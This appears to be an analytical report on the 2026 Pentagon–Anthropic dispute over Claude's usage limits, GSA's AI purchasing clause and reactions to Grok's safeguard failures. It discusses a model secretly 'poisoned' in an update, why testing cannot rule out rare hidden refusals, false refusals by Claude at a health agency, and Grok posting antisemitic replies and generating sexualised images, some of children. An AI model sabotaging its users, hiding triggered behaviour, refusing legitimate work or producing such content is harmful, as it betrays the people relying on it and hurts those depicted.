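Banks may have little leverage over their AI suppliers, but the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, can threaten a supplier with much more than a lost contract. In early 2026 it demanded that Anthropic lift its last two limits on military use of Claude. When Anthropic refused, the department tried to cut the company off from every business that sells to the armed forces.

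### Claude Gov and its limits

The department began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis company, according to a court order posted as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. In March 2025 it moved to Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers. In July 2025 its AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

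Claude Gov had weaker safeguards than the Claude that businesses buy. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version's monitoring can detect harmful activity and sometimes stop it, while Claude Gov's monitor only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't affect what the model does.

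The usage policy for the military was also looser. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. Anthropic could not technically enforce either ban or directly see how the department used the model. The department was therefore asking Anthropic to remove two prohibitions from a contract, not to retrain a model or switch off a filter.

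These prohibitions had not bothered the department before. After 18 months of vetting, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the prohibitions were in force.

### From "any lawful use" to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing all lawful uses. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

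Anthropic had different reasons for the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. A better model might remove that objection. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address. A "lawful use" clause would not prevent those practices, and a better model would make them easier.

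The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, Anthropic's bans on these uses did not block anything the department planned to do, and the department was objecting to a supplier's power to forbid any use at all.

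Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a ban. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander could take it as a requirement to phone a supplier in the middle of an operation. Amodei has maintained that the limits concern broad areas of use, not operational decisions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

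Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would treat Claude as a danger, labelling the company a supply chain risk and shutting it out of government work. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and get it without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

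Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that they were "very close".

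Most of the pressure on Anthropic came from the threat of losing other customers. The department's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because other agencies and military contractors would have to leave too.

### The wish for fewer limits and the fear of tampering

The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on what it could do with Claude, and it feared that Anthropic might change the model against its wishes. A customer can deal with unwanted limits by renegotiating or switching suppliers, and with the risk of unwanted changes by pinning a version, testing it, and deciding for itself when to accept the next one.

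The department already had that second kind of protection, and more of it than almost any business. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a Claude Gov model once it is deployed. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model. The department and outside cloud companies then test it, and the department decides whether to deploy it. The insurer with the pinned model has far less control, since Anthropic can put a new filter in front of that model overnight.

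Michael combined the two complaints in a four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation. He wrote that Anthropic's restrictive terms amounted to an "operational veto" and that this met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. He also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war, and that the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data.

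The government then changed its account of the danger. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the final hearing, government lawyers said that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a new version that it had secretly "poisoned".

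Anthropic could not have settled the government's fear of tampering by accepting the "any lawful use" clause, because the government argued that the company might tamper with a model whatever the contract said. A supplier planning sabotage could sign the clause and go ahead anyway. By openly refusing to sign, a supplier at least makes its position known to the customer.

Testing can't rule out a hidden change. Suppose the department put 10,000 realistic prompts to a new model and the model refused none of them. By a common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of tests), the department could be 95% confident only that the true refusal rate was below 3 in 10,000. A system that handled 100,000 such prompts a day might still refuse up to 30. If only a rare battlefield situation triggered the refusal, testing might never reveal it.

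But this is equally true of a model from OpenAI or Google. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining objection was its distrust of Anthropic. Lawfare, a website on national security law, acknowledged that Claude raised some real concerns about vendor reliability from the government's perspective, but argued that Hegseth's and Trump's actions had serious legal problems.

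### Judge Lin's rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each procurement law. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March while the case continued. She wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the designation went beyond the law it was based on. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all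 business between contractors and Anthropic, and conceded that no statute allowed it.

Lin found the fear of sabotage difficult to reconcile with the government's own conduct. Besides Michael's "very close" email, she cited discussions with the White House in April about Mythos, Anthropic's new model, and news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it.

Her judgment protected Anthropic's freedom to argue for its terms in public without government punishment. It did not uphold the two limits, and the department remained free to drop Claude and buy from a developer with no such restrictions.

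### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 8 April it declined to suspend that designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply decline to buy the model if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

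The court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas. The Act covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the last phrase, like the rest of the list, required malice. The majority read the phrase neutrally, as meaning something close to operating or controlling the product. In its view, a supplier's actions count under the Act regardless of its motives. Anthropic quotes this part of the opinion in its later petition, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

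The government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account of the ruling. The majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. But every developer trains its own models, and most replace them regularly. By that reasoning, any developer can "manipulate" what it sells, and whether it avoids the designation depends largely on whether the secretary can give a reasonable ground for distrusting it.

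One ground in this case was that Claude had refused government requests. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes evidence that the model had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The Department of War feared that lives might be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court's majority considered that fear reasonable.

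Judge Lin had described what appears to be the same episode very differently. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. Many business customers encounter false refusals like these. If a court can treat them as evidence of a security risk, a developer that sells to the US military has a new reason to loosen its filters.

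The courts also differed over a remark about a military operation. According to Steptoe's summary, the majority relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate Claude's terms of use. Lin found only that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to a software vendor. The record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability, the law or something else. Amodei had told the department before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

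The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It accepted that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech but held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. Lin had concluded that the contract dispute alone would not have led to such measures, citing the timing and Hegseth's complaints about "arrogance" and ideology.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe, she thought the Act required the same malicious intent as the law in the California case, and that the department had therefore used it unlawfully. The majority had not accused Anthropic of malice, so the judges disagreed mainly about what "manipulate" means.

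Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, by the same judges or by the full court. It argued that the majority had applied a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to practically every government contractor. Foretek (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360 that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending two days later. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because since 2018 that court had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. In the California case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was expected to appeal.

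### What customers, contractors and rivals defended

Anthropic's customers had about four weeks to react between the ban and Judge Lin's injunction. Others joined the dispute later through court filings. Few of them defended the two limits:

| Group | Response | What it defended |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian agencies | Many stopped using Claude within days | Nothing, since they were following the president's order |
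| Government contractors | Reviewed or ended their reliance on Claude | Their government contracts |
| Commercial customers | Asked Anthropic what the ban meant for them | Their own position |
| Trade associations | Filed briefs for Anthropic | Members' products, and fair treatment of suppliers |
| OpenAI | Announced its own deal with the Pentagon | No public position in the court record |
| Employees of AI companies | Filed briefs in their own names | Open debate about the risks of AI |
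| Former security officials and Catholic theologians | Supported a rehearing | Anthropic's position, including its limits |

The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The health department told employees to work out where they depended on Claude and what could replace it. These responses show how quickly public bodies can drop a model when they have to, but not whether the agencies wanted the usage limits removed.

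Contractors chose under pressure, and many of those using Claude in government work looked for ways to stop relying on it. One partner, which had an annual contract with Anthropic worth several million dollars, moved its work for the US Food and Drug Administration to a competing model, even though that work didn't involve weapons or surveillance. More than 100 enterprise customers contacted Anthropic to express "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about the company and the consequences of dealing with it.

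These facts come from declarations by Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to stress the damage, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated them as undisputed. Judge Lin described customers asking about the effects of the ban, but recorded none that had urged Anthropic to keep the limits or to give them up.

The government noted that Anthropic's revenue grew in the months after the ban. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was in force at the time. Still, the growth suggests that once the legal threat had eased, commercial customers as a group did not mind the two limits enough to leave, though Anthropic could have lost some of them and still grown. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

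Trade associations for government contractors gave Lin the fullest account of the damage to other companies. They described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray", and said that members might have to rebuild products containing work done with Claude. They also feared that the government could do the same to their members without findings or process. A brief from Industry Trade Associations (2026) also supported Anthropic in Washington.

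The groups that filed there included TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large cloud companies. Hegseth's announcement, as worded, would have forced any cloud company that sold Claude and also sold services to the military to give up one or the other. Cloud companies could therefore oppose the ban without having a view on autonomous weapons. Readers also can't tell from a joint brief what any single member wanted.

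Hegseth had told Amodei that he could choose from many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a message to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". As a competitor, he was not a neutral judge of the contract, but the episode shows that a developer's refusal can achieve little when the customer can turn to another vendor the same day.

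Some employees of Anthropic's rivals filed briefs supporting the company. Staff of OpenAI and Google filed one in Washington in their personal capacities, and 38 people working at major AI companies filed another in California. The California group warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing "catastrophic misuse" in public.

The clearest support for Anthropic's position came from people who were not acting as customers. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and Catholic theologians urged the full court to rehear the case. They argued that Anthropic's position strengthened America's lead in AI and agreed with Catholic teaching, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026).

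### Working with Claude after the designation

Contractors have been able to keep using Claude for some work. During the California case, the Justice Department said that the designation did not stop them from using it for civilian agencies or private customers. It also did not stop them from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note by the law firm Wiley. These assurances concerned the designation that Lin later struck down.

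The surviving designation leaves contractors less certain about what they must do. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that those with the relevant clauses in their contracts may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products, report this to the government, and stop if the department tells them to. But Steptoe noted in October that the department still had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly. Steptoe added that the department had suggested banning Claude from certain systems even when contractors weren't using it for military work, and that such a ban might exceed the department's powers.

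Suppose a contractor has 300 programmers, of whom 60 work on military projects. It could keep Claude for the other 240 and buy a second tool for the 60. It would then have to record which tool produced which code, because a component written for an airline might later end up in a military aircraft. The contractor may decide it is simpler to move all 300 to the second tool, in which case the government's ban would also change the tool it uses on work for private customers.

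### How far the case applies to ordinary businesses

The Pentagon could blacklist Anthropic and so threaten the revenue it earned from thousands of other customers, whereas an ordinary business, such as an insurer, can only threaten to withdraw its own spending. Even so, Anthropic kept the two limits it cared about most, so an ordinary customer that asked it to drop them would presumably be less likely to succeed.

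Anthropic's concessions may be more relevant. It had dropped most of its usage restrictions for the military before the talks broke down, and had built a version of Claude that monitored less. Commercial customers also seek programmes with fewer restrictions, though for much less sensitive purposes. When a developer loosens limits in a separate version, its other customers keep the same model and have no change to object to. The insurer would have had no practical reason to know that Claude Gov's monitor could not intervene.

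Commercial customers' silence about the two limits is also weak evidence of how they view safeguards in general. Insurers and banks don't run autonomous weapons, so they had nothing to gain from lifting the bans. They might react differently to a change in a filter that protected their own policyholders or borrowers.

The department's fear of unwanted changes is much closer to an ordinary customer's concerns. A hospital, like an army, may worry that a model will refuse a request in an emergency, or that the developer will replace it with one that behaves differently. It might well want a fixed model, its own tests and control over when each update happens, as the department had with Claude Gov.

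Such control would also make a faulty model harder to correct. If researchers found a dangerous flaw in a deployed Claude Gov model, Anthropic could not add a filter or switch the model off. It could only offer a replacement and wait for the department to accept it. A customer with a sealed copy can block a correction even without the commercial pressure that worried O'Brien and colleagues, because the developer can't change the model without the customer's help.

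## The US government's purchasing clause for language models

The Pentagon fought over usage limits with a single developer, while GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, tried to put similar demands into its contracts with every company that sells it AI. It used a standard clause, numbered 552.239-7001, which now applies to new GSA purchases of language models. The clause binds developers that sell directly to the government, as well as software firms and resellers that build on another company's model.

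### The March draft

GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* of 6 March 2026 called for a model that would not change without warning and had fewer limits.

Before replacing or discontinuing a model, a contractor had to use "reasonable effort" to give the agency access to both the old model and its successor. The overlap had to last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The contractor also had to report certain changes within seven days of identifying them. These included changes that materially weakened "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints impacting lawful usage", increased bias, or made outputs less truthful.

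Anthropic and OpenAI normally give API customers more than thirty days' notice before they retire a model, and the recommended successor is often available for most of that time. The thirty-day rule would have mattered more for finished products such as chat assistants, where a supplier can replace the model overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025.

The draft also gave the government a licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose", and said the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. A note by the law firm Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, discussed these terms in the context of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused very similar wording eight days earlier.

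However, contractors did not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. The ban on refusals therefore covered usage policies and filters outside the model, but not refusals that the developer had trained into it. For example, if an agency's fraud investigators asked how people forge disability certificates and a filter blocked the question because of the developer's policy, the contractor would have to get the block lifted. The contractor would not have to remove a trained refusal to the same question, although the investigators might not be able to tell which kind of refusal they had received.

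A contractor that switched off a filter to comply with this ban might have had to report within seven days that it had weakened a guardrail. The two rules make sense together if GSA wanted agencies rather than suppliers to decide which limits applied to the agencies' work.

The draft made a reseller responsible for the developer's compliance, so the reseller could have broken its contract whenever Anthropic's classifier, which the reseller did not control, blocked a lawful request. But the draft also let an agency and its contractor negotiate revisions to the licence and the rules on changes in an individual order.

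### What survived in the June and final texts

GSA published a second draft on 17 June and the final text on 28 September. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two drafts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes much of the final text, and *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (The Legal 500, 2026) gives the clause's deadlines.

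| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the clause applies | Contracts for AI capabilities | Where a language model processes government data | Where a language model is a material feature of the purchase and handles government data |
| Use for any lawful purpose | Required | Removed | No return reported |
| Refusals based on a supplier's policies | Banned | Ban removed | No return reported |
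| Access to old and new models | Reasonable effort to give 30 or 15 days | None in Pullin and colleagues' summary | Best efforts to give access to the successor when another company retires the model |
| Notice of a new model | 30 days before | 30 days before | 30 days before, or 5 business days after the developer's retirement notice |
| Notice of weaker guardrails | Within 7 days | Within 7 days for changes that raise safety concerns | Within 7 days |
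| Emergency changes | No exception | Notice as soon as practicable | A separate rule |
| Government tests | At any time | At any time | Allowed |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |

The licence in the June draft covered only the work defined in the contract and the features the supplier sold commercially. GSA also renamed the section on changes from "change management" to "Change Notification", according to Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026).

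All three versions of the clause override a supplier's commercial terms where they conflict. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) predicts that suppliers will keep objecting to this. The March version banned refusals, so it would have overridden a usage policy that forbade a lawful government use. With that ban removed, a usage policy no longer clearly conflicts with the clause, so a developer can probably still enforce it.

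The final clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", a change that GSA can make before formal rulemaking. It covers new solicitations and the contracts that result from them. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts "with appropriate consideration" (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*). This normally means that the supplier gets something in return. GSA must still hold a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, so the text could change again.

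### What suppliers opposed

GSA first gave suppliers two weeks to comment on the March draft, then extended the deadline to 3 April. Critics objected to the draft's broad scope, ban on foreign AI components and unlimited licence. Pullin and colleagues had singled out the licence and the ban on refusals as serious practical problems for contractors that use commercial models with built-in safeguards. They later advised contractors to record each time a model declined a government-related question, as evidence of limits outside their control.

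GSA received over 75 comments on the June draft. Suppliers disagreed about who should bear the remaining duties. BSA, a software industry group, wanted the clause to cover only model developers, because companies that merely provide a service built on a model would probably be unable to comply. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes models, argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", as Will reported. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but said the duties that contractors would have to pass on to open-weight developers were unworkable.

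GSA came closer to Nvidia's position. In the final text, contractors pass duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data. If a contractor downloads an open-weight model and runs it itself, the model's developer would therefore normally have no duties under the clause. A developer that hosts the model would have duties because it would receive the agency's data.

Suppliers and civil liberties groups also opposed the rules on political neutrality, which came from a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order directed agencies to buy only models that met two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The March draft called for contractors to make "commercial efforts" to meet similar principles. The June draft required them to "ensure" compliance, although a company that resells a model has little say in how the developer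 trains it. The final text calls only for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the change and said it reflected how unworkable the requirement had been, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*.

GSA dropped the ban on refusals in June, probably at least partly because of industry objections. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes "substantial pushback from industry" against the March draft, and the ban was among the terms that suppliers would have found hardest to meet. In October, a GSA spokesperson said that the agency had used the feedback to reduce duplicated work, clarify duties and "improve commercial workability", but did not mention the ban.

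Many of these suppliers are business customers of the developers. In the comments and legal advice described here, they mainly wanted to avoid liability for a model they didn't control, and they did not defend the developers' safeguards on their merits.

### How the notice rules work

Suppose an agency uses a contractor's assistant, built on a pinned Claude model, to answer questions about benefits. Anthropic announces that it will retire the model in 60 days. The contractor has five business days, or about a week, to tell the agency, which could leave the agency about 53 days. The contractor must also make its best efforts to provide access to the successor, but The Legal 500 mentions no minimum period for testing it. If the assistant instead ran on an OpenAI preview model that was withdrawn on two weeks' notice, the agency might have only seven days.

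If the contractor itself decides to switch models, it must give the agency 30 days' written notice. This gives contractors a reason to pin versions. An alias might switch to a new model only a week or so after that model's release, which would leave the contractor too little time to give notice, assuming the clause counts the switch as replacing a model.

The rule on weakened safeguards covers any "material change that materially increases" bias, decreases guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the model perform less well or less truthfully. The contractor has seven calendar days to report such a change, and can report it after it has happened. If the benefits assistant handled 2,000 conversations a day, it could handle 14,000 with a weaker filter before the agency learned of the change.

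The delay could be longer if the developer doesn't tell the contractor about a change. In the March and June drafts, the seven days for reporting a change began when the contractor identified it. A contractor that learned of a looser filter a month late could therefore have reported it five weeks after the change and still met the deadline. The Legal 500 advises contractors to write agreements that require suppliers to share such information.

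Even so, OpenAI's standard agreement gives ordinary customers no comparable right to be told when a safeguard is weakened. GSA's rule also favours safeguards. It explicitly covers weaker guardrails, but it covers a stricter filter only if the filter makes the model perform materially worse, for example by refusing many legitimate questions.

Notice does not let the agency block the change. The consent clause in GSA's separate agreement with OpenAI goes further, but it applies mainly to stricter filters, while the notice rule mainly covers weaker ones. OpenAI could both give notice of a change and ask for consent to it.

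The clause also lets developers correct a dangerous model quickly. The June draft required contractors to report unplanned changes, and changes resulting from a security emergency, as soon as practicable. The final text also has a separate rule for emergencies. A developer that discovered a way around its safeguards could therefore add a new classifier at once, and contractors could report the change afterwards.

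Contractors must also disclose whether anyone has modified the model to meet a foreign government's requirements, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Anthropic's text watermark, which it introduced to comply with the EU's AI Act, appears to qualify. A contractor that sells Claude may therefore have to tell agencies about the watermark, which other customers could easily miss.

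### Testing, suspension and power over the model's design

Under the final text, which Will quotes, the government may run automated tests on the model for bias, accuracy, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. These tests could help an agency find a weakened safeguard without waiting for a report. With about 66 suitable questions for each version, the agency would usually detect a weakening as large as GPT-4's tightening in 2023, if someone kept running the test.

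The June draft would let the government keep its tests secret unless it took action against a supplier for bias. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model just to pass the tests, but it also makes it harder for a supplier to know what it must fix.

After a bad result, the agency can stop using the model. The final text allows suspension "at any time", whereas both drafts tied it to performance problems. Suspension is a real threat only if the agency can manage without the model. The clause helps somewhat by requiring the contractor to let the agency export its data in standard formats and not to materially obstruct a move to another service. But unless the contracting officer decides otherwise, the contractor deletes any fine-tuned weights when the contract ends. The agency would then have its data but need to fine-tune and test another model.

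Only one provision of the clause covers the model's training. It requires contractors to make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model to give accurate and objective answers and to acknowledge uncertainty. It doesn't specify which requests a developer's model should refuse, and a reseller that never trains models can do little beyond choosing and configuring one carefully. The financial risk is also limited. If the government ends an order because the contractor breaks its terms, the contractor pays decommissioning costs of at most 25% of the order's value, or $1 million on a $4 million order.

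The tests could still influence a model's design. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that the wording on ideological content could become code for refusing to work with a supplier whose content the government disliked. To avoid this, a developer might change its model before any suspension. If it sold the same model to everyone, its private customers would get the changed answers too. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) calls the federal government the world's largest purchaser of goods and services, and notes that the government's rules can affect how companies develop products.

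This influence would come from the government's spending, since the clause gives it no right to a different model. GSA obtained notice of changes, permission to test and the freedom to stop using a model, but not the power to overrule a developer's refusals. The benefits agency could ask Anthropic to lift a filter that blocked its investigators' questions. If Anthropic refused, the agency would have to do without those answers or buy a less restrictive model from another company.

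## How Grok's institutional customers reacted to weaker safeguards

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a less restrictive model that Musk promotes as less censored than its rivals. It answers users in public on X, the social network he owns. Grok's safeguards failed badly in July 2025 and again the following winter, while US agencies and Microsoft were deciding whether to buy or resell it. If large customers value safeguards for their own sake, xAI should have lost business because of these failures.

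### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Grok's account on X replies when users mention it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated the software that passes instructions to this account. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported xAI's explanation that the update had accidentally added old instructions. xAI traced Grok's tendency to echo whatever users wrote, including hate speech, to three of them. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to keep its reply engaging, as a human would.

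On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off the account's replies that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update. It then deleted the old instructions, tested Grok on simulated versions of the posts that had triggered the replies, and published the new instructions.

xAI may also have loosened Grok on purpose. Over the 4 July weekend, it had added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* The company's explanation doesn't mention this line, which it later removed. Both changes could have contributed.

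xAI said that the fault was independent of the language model and affected no other service that used one. This is plausible, because API customers write their own instructions and would not have received the ones meant for X. If the insurer had been using Grok to sort claims that day, its results would probably have stayed the same. But no outside check of xAI's statement is known. A business also had reason to worry about a model that a few sentences could turn hateful, since its own users might type something similar.

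### Microsoft and the government in the summer of 2025

On 14 July, six days after the posts, the Defense Department gave xAI an agreement worth up to $200 million (Fortune, 2025). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received similar agreements. The department had probably chosen xAI before the posts, since such awards normally take longer than six days. However, a September letter from Senator Warren's office (2025) questioned the award and quoted a former Pentagon contracting official, who said it "came out of nowhere" after other companies had been under consideration for months. The department is not known to have delayed the award or added conditions because of the posts.

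GSA seems to have hesitated over a deal with xAI. Its officials met the company on 4 June to discuss one, but GSA left xAI out when it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August. Two sources told Wired they believed GSA had dropped xAI because of Grok's hateful posts, according to FedScoop. GSA replied that it treated all companies equally.

The pressure for caution apparently came from staff. A week after the posts, managers were still asking "Where are we on Grok?", one employee said, according to The Independent. Politics is another possible explanation. Musk had fallen out with President Trump in June, and Trump had threatened to cancel Musk's companies' government contracts, although the quarrel had not stopped the Pentagon's award.

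GSA signed an agreement with xAI on 25 September, 79 days after the posts. A GSA official said in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* that the agency's AI safety team had first tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for bias and tried to reproduce the July faults. The agency concluded that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines and said it would keep monitoring the model.

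Microsoft responded similarly. It had sold Grok 3 through its Azure cloud since May (Jackson, 2025, *Microsoft Adds Musk's Grok Models to Azure AI Foundry, Risks OpenAI's Disapproval*). When Grok 4 came out, Microsoft's red team, which attacks models to find their faults, reported "ugly" results, so Microsoft at first offered the model only to selected customers, according to *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025), which summarised reporting by The Verge.

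Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all Azure customers on 29 September. It said it had worked with xAI for a month to "enhance responsible design". It also switched on its own content filter by default and warned that Grok 4 was "not a deploy and forget model". Microsoft named no change that xAI had made to the model in its announcement, though as a large reseller it may have persuaded xAI to tighten a safeguard.

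### The sexualised images and xAI's restrictions

Around the end of 2025, xAI began selling Grok Business, at $30 per user per month, and Grok Enterprise, for larger organisations. At about the same time, it let everyone on X, including people with free accounts, create and edit images with Grok. Users asked Grok to undress women in photographs or put them in revealing swimwear, and it often did.

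Grok produced an estimated 4.4 million images between 29 December and 9 January, according to *Propada li Grok?*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug. About 1.8 million were sexualised images of women, and about 23,000 showed children. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) cited a higher estimate of more than three million sexual images.

On 9 January xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers. Critics called the restriction "insulting" and "not effective", according to *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026). Capacity's *Grok turns off AI image generator for most users* (2026) reported that people without a subscription could still edit images. Paying customers kept image generation, so a business that used Grok to make pictures had no reason to object to the restriction. Months later, Grok was still hosting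 sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

The known pressure on xAI came from governments, lawmakers, victims and the wider public. WYSU (2026) reported that Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok by 12 January, and that the UK's online safety regulator announced an investigation that day. US state attorneys general also investigated, focusing mainly on what xAI offered the public. An app store could likewise remove the Grok app without affecting companies that use the API. No business customer is known to have asked xAI for the January restrictions or the July correction.

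### Federal agencies after the images

On 12 January, three days after xAI restricted the images, Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would put Grok on its networks. PBS reported that he made the announcement at the Texas site of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. In February xAI reached a deal to put Grok on classified systems. It had accepted the "all lawful uses" wording that Anthropic was refusing at the time.

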